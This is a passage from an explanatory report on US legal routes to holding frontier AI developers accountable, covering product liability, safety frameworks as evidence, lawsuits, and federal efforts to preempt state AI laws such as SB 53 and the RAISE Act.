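### Is a model a product?

Under product liability law, a company that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. In California, once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule would be very useful to people suing a frontier developer, since outsiders can rarely explain why a model behaved as it did.

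The rule applies only to products, though, and courts have traditionally not counted services or ideas as products. The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to features of its design, such as poor age checks, but not where she objected to ideas the characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

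The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, and the free speech question is still open. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, it has come up again in a lawsuit by a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

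Product liability covers products that a company puts on the market. It is therefore better suited to harm from a released model, and would be little help to someone harmed by a model that the company was still testing.

### Safety frameworks as evidence

A jury deciding what a reasonable frontier developer would do needs a standard for comparison, which a published safety framework could provide. If the defendant's framework requires staff to watch every hacking test in real time and nobody was watching, the plaintiff can show the jury that the company itself thought this precaution necessary. Rivals' frameworks could help too, because a company can't easily call a precaution impractical when its competitors take it.

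Courts usually accept a company's internal rules as evidence without treating them as the legal standard. Otherwise, a company that promised more than the law required would be worse off than one that promised nothing. But a company that takes on a task to protect other people can be liable for negligent undertaking if it does the task carelessly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim, alongside negligence and product liability. SB 53 could strengthen such arguments in California because it requires the largest developers to follow their frameworks.

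Like the FTC Act, this gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, though a jury could still find that a vague framework set too low a standard.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for rules

General law can apply to conduct that no legislature thought of. Bonta sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack, under laws that don't mention AI.

Lawsuits can also end in something close to regulation. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using cartoons and most billboards in their advertising. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009, 11 years later. A settlement with OpenAI could require the company to seal its test environments, admit outside inspectors and report promptly to the state, and a court could punish the company for breaking those terms. The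 settlement would not bind Google or Anthropic unless they signed it too, though they might copy its terms to avoid being sued next.

But litigation is so slow that a developer could replace its models several times before a judge decided whether the first one had been safe to test. Local governments in California began the lead paint case in 2000, and the companies settled it for $305 million in 2019. Florida's suit against OpenAI spent part of its first few months in federal court before a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

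Results also vary from state to state. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance law did not cover marketing a product. Oklahoma judges would presumably be skeptical of a nuisance claim against an AI developer, while California judges might accept it. A new attorney general can also drop a predecessor's case or settle it cheaply.

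The most serious weakness concerns the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is

0.01 × $2 trillion = $20 billion

but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only

0.01 × $400 billion = $4 billion

A precaution that cost $10 billion and removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Even if the courts worked perfectly, victims would recover at most a fifth of their losses. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference, but general law doesn't require frontier developers to carry it. States may also lose some of these claims, because Congress can override state liability law as well as state AI statutes.

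## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws without enacting any rules of its own, which would leave frontier developers with fewer duties than they have now. For example, if Congress overrode California's SB 53 without replacing it, developers' safety frameworks would go back to being voluntary commitments.

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to pass roughly this kind of preemption, and President Trump then sought part of it by executive order. None of these efforts has removed a frontier law so far, though they may have discouraged some states from passing one.

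### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first attempt in the 2025 budget bill, later named the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Their proposed moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. No state had a frontier law yet. The moratorium would have made the laws passed since then unenforceable until 2035, and states might not have passed them at all.

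To fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. A state that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to suspend its AI laws. An equal share would have been $10 million, which California could easily have turned down. Critics argued that the wording also endangered a state's share of the existing $42 billion broadband program, which would have been much harder to give up.

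Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that 40 attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators opposed it. Marsha Blackburn and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

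That vote understated support for preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to lose, and several others in the majority would probably have supported a ban on state AI laws if it had come with federal rules.

### Two defense bills

In November 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither chamber's version contained such a clause, and Scalise had not published a text, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reported that lawmakers were wary of banning state rules without a national framework and feared that deepfakes and AI-assisted scams would spread unchecked. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense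 bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said he was still looking at other places (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). The bill became law without a preemption clause.

The next defense bill could also preempt state AI laws. In the December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), none of the nine division titles mentions those laws. But the bill also covers water projects and forest management, so sponsors can evidently attach unrelated subjects, and a division called "Other Matters" could include a preemption provision.

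### What the executive order of December 2025 produced

Nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard, and for action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress passes that standard. The order gave federal officials six main assignments.

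| Assignment | Due | Result | SB 53 or RAISE Act named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; joined its first lawsuit, against Colorado, in April | No |
| Commerce Department: list of onerous state laws | March 11 | Missing in late June, with no sign of it since | No list to name them |
| Commerce Department: conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11 | Missing in late June, with no sign of them since | No conditions to name them |
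| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): statement on laws that make models alter truthful outputs | March 11 | Proposed in July; no final version has appeared | Announcement names only Colorado's law |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Waiting for the list | No |
| White House advisers: proposal for legislation | No date | Published on March 20 | No |

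The order mentions only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But two of the order's instructions closely fit the frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist mostly of disclosure and reporting duties. Commerce must identify state laws that may compel developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution, and the FCC must consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

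The Commerce Department's list matters most because several other steps depend on it. The department can use it to refer laws to the task force, it determines which states lose broadband money, and the FCC's 90-day period starts when it is published. As of June 22, the Justice Department was the only agency that had met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). S&P Global reports that Republican Representatives Evans and Langworthy tried to get the RAISE Act included on the list, saying it made New York a "de facto national regulator". They also objected to its annual audits, which the final act does not require.

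*Broadband money.* The condition would apply to funds left over after states pay for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) puts the total at $21 billion. Across the 56 states and territories in the program, the average share is

$21 billion ÷ 56 = $375 million

That is enough to worry a governor, but Congress created the program to extend internet access, and an agency generally can't add a condition to a grant unless a statute allows it. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", an implicit concession that the law may not allow it. In April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick promised guidance within two months. It had not arrived by late June, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026). The delay has left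 every state waiting, including those with no AI law that the administration dislikes.

The FTC's proposed policy statement treats it as deceptive for a company to distort a model's answers toward an undisclosed ideological goal. The FTC (2026) argues that a state law requiring such distortion is "impliedly preempted", and gives Colorado's law as its example. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), Colorado had already revised that law. The International Center for Law & Economics told the commission that implied preemption fits the FTC Act poorly. Even if the FTC is right, its theory hardly affects the frontier laws, because making a company publish its safety framework doesn't change what its model tells users.

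FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the commission would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. California's attorney general and 23 other attorneys general had already objected to FCC preemption in December 2025. The commission regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, and Congress hasn't given it authority over AI models. A court could block preemption for that reason. In 2019, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to override all state net neutrality laws, holding that it couldn't preempt state rules in an area where it had no power to regulate.

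### The White House's proposal to Congress

The request for legislation led to the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a short list of recommendations. In it, the White House (2026) advised Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It also advised against creating any new federal body to write rules for AI.

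The framework mentions frontier developers in one recommendation, which says Congress should ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. It does not propose that developers test their models, publish safety policies or report incidents. If Congress enacted the framework as written, it would almost certainly override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and no federal duties would replace them.

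States could still enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection, so California could probably continue its deception claim against OpenAI. Its nuisance claim would be more doubtful, because a court order about how OpenAI tests unreleased models looks much like regulation of AI development. States also could not penalize developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", such as a customer's misuse of a model. That restriction might also block some private lawsuits.

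### Why the president needs Congress or a court

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order has that effect only if the president is using a power that Congress or the Constitution gave him. President George W. Bush told state courts by memorandum to reconsider certain criminal cases so that the United States would comply with an international judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum couldn't override Texas's procedural rules.

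Trump's order doesn't claim to cancel any state law, so a developer that violated SB 53 could not use the order as a defense. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) advised clients in June 2026 that state AI laws would be enforceable until courts ruled or Congress acted. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The second argument is hard to make against state frontier laws because the federal government has declined to regulate frontier developers, leaving no federal rules for those laws to conflict with.

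### Pork, interstate commerce and compelled speech

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or excessively burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is the basis for the executive order's objection to states regulating beyond their borders.

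The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law mainly changed farms elsewhere. The producers argued that a law with such large effects outside the state was almost automatically invalid, and all nine justices rejected that rule. The producers also lost their argument that the burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive compared with the law's benefits to California, although four justices would have let them try to prove it.

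After *Ross*, SB 53 and the RAISE Act look fairly safe from this kind of challenge because they treat local and out-of-state developers alike and their paperwork costs large developers very little. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, concedes that the ruling narrowed the doctrine but argues that the doctrine is "far from dormant". That may well be true of stricter laws. If California gained the power its governor's office proposed in November and ordered a developer to shut down a model, customers in the other 49 states could lose it too. A court would have to give that burden much more weight than the cost of writing a report.

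The First Amendment is probably a bigger threat to the existing laws. It limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. But in preliminary rulings in 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found parts of two state disclosure laws probably unconstitutional. One required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought both forced companies to give opinions on contested subjects.

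A developer could argue that its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is also an opinion on a contested subject. California could reply that SB 53 concerns physical danger from a product, as a drug warning does, and lets the company describe its practices in its own words. Incident reports seem easiest to defend because they are mostly factual. The requirement to publish risk assessments is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, and a judge might strike it down while leaving the rest of the act in place.

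### xAI's suit against Colorado

The Justice Department has tested its approach against a Colorado law that has little to do with catastrophic risk. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and college admissions. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the law was due to take effect. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

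On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was joining the case with a different legal argument. It claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection both by making companies prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The announcement does not mention interstate commerce, which the executive order lists as the first ground for such challenges.

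Colorado's attorney general quickly agreed to a pause. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on April 27, a magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement without ruling on either constitutional claim. The Washington Legal Foundation calls the pause the task force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement", which overstates the court's role.

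The pause is still valuable to xAI. Colorado can't pursue violations that happen up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes its regulations. If Colorado finishes them on January 15, 2027, for example, xAI can wait until February 12 to file. If the court then rules on May 3, Colorado can't pursue any company for violations that happen through May 17.

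The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed one, SB 26-189, on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot because it drops many of the disputed provisions.

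Little of this would help a challenge to the frontier laws. The equal protection claim doesn't apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they don't deal with race or sex. xAI's speech claim applies only partly, because xAI objected mainly to a law that would shape its model's output, whereas the frontier laws require the company itself to disclose information. The task force may also struggle to find a company willing to sue. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that the Justice Department relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case and would find it harder to sue alone. OpenAI and Anthropic would be awkward plaintiffs because they supported Illinois's similar frontier law.

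Even so, the case shows how a federal challenge can work without a court ruling. Within weeks, Colorado stopped defending the original version of its law. A state that wanted to keep its law might have held out, but it would have needed money and patience to fight both a rich company and the federal government.

### One national standard

The best case for a single standard is that a frontier developer usually offers the same model everywhere. If California requires a change to how a company trains its next model, people in Ohio get the changed model too, although they had no vote on the law. When several states regulate the same developer, the strictest rule on each point can become the national rule, and the combination may be one that no legislature would have chosen. The federal government also has classified information and weapons experts that states lack.

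Supporters of preemption usually put more weight on the number of state laws. States introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145 of them, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). But MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found only 26 laws with broad mandates for private companies. Most of the state laws were narrow measures against specific harms. The executive order expresses particular concern about startups, but the frontier laws impose few duties on small companies.

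These arguments support a federal law with real duties in it, but not the removal of state duties while Congress decides what it wants. Removing them would create a uniform standard only by leaving developers with no frontier rules to follow, and it would make no use of federal expertise because federal experts would have nothing to enforce.

### State experiments

Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. The Hugging Face attack has already revealed that California's frontier law defined reportable incidents too narrowly, a mistake Congress can now avoid. Illinois will show whether annual outside audits find anything, and New York whether companies can meet a 72-hour deadline.

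State laws also provide a fallback if Congress never acts. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen, and by 2018 every state had one. Congress still hasn't passed a general law on the subject. Companies have coped with 50 versions, though they have spent a good deal on lawyers.

The argument that states can serve as laboratories for policy is weaker for catastrophes than for data breaches. Breaches are common enough that researchers can compare states and see which rules work, but they can't do that with engineered pandemics. A failure in one state could also harm all the others, whereas Brandeis assumed that a state could experiment without risk to the rest of the country. States can still learn from one another about procedure, such as which reports officials use, but they can't easily find out whose law made a disaster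 less likely.

States seem to have the better claim to regulate frontier AI developers until Congress enacts duties at least as strong as theirs. After that, a single standard would make sense for reporting forms and technical tests, where differences between states add little. The case for letting states go further on safety would depend on how well the federal agency did its job.

### Has the threat changed what states enact?

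Colorado is the clearest example of a state that retreated, and the National Law Review attributes the replacement of its AI law partly to pressure from the administration. But Governor Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, he supported the 2025 moratorium, and the legislature had already postponed the law once when Trump issued his order. The federal lawsuit probably affected the timing and helped people in Colorado who already wanted a narrower law.

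The White House has also lobbied state legislators directly. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change bills it disliked. In February 2026 it opposed a Utah bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans, and the bill did not become law. Direct lobbying may be the most effective part of the campaign, because a Republican legislator has much more to lose from a quarrel with the White House than from an FTC policy statement.

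The threat has had less effect on the big Democratic states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the executive order. She had negotiated weaker penalties, but the industry had been pressing her for months, so the order may not explain them. Illinois then went further than New York or California by adding audits. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to.

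The count of laws states have passed doesn't include bills that legislators dropped or never wrote. Several smaller states might have copied SB 53 by now if they hadn't feared a lawsuit or the loss of their broadband money. Since developers already have to follow the California law nationwide in practice, a copy in a smaller state might have added little except another attorney general who could enforce it.
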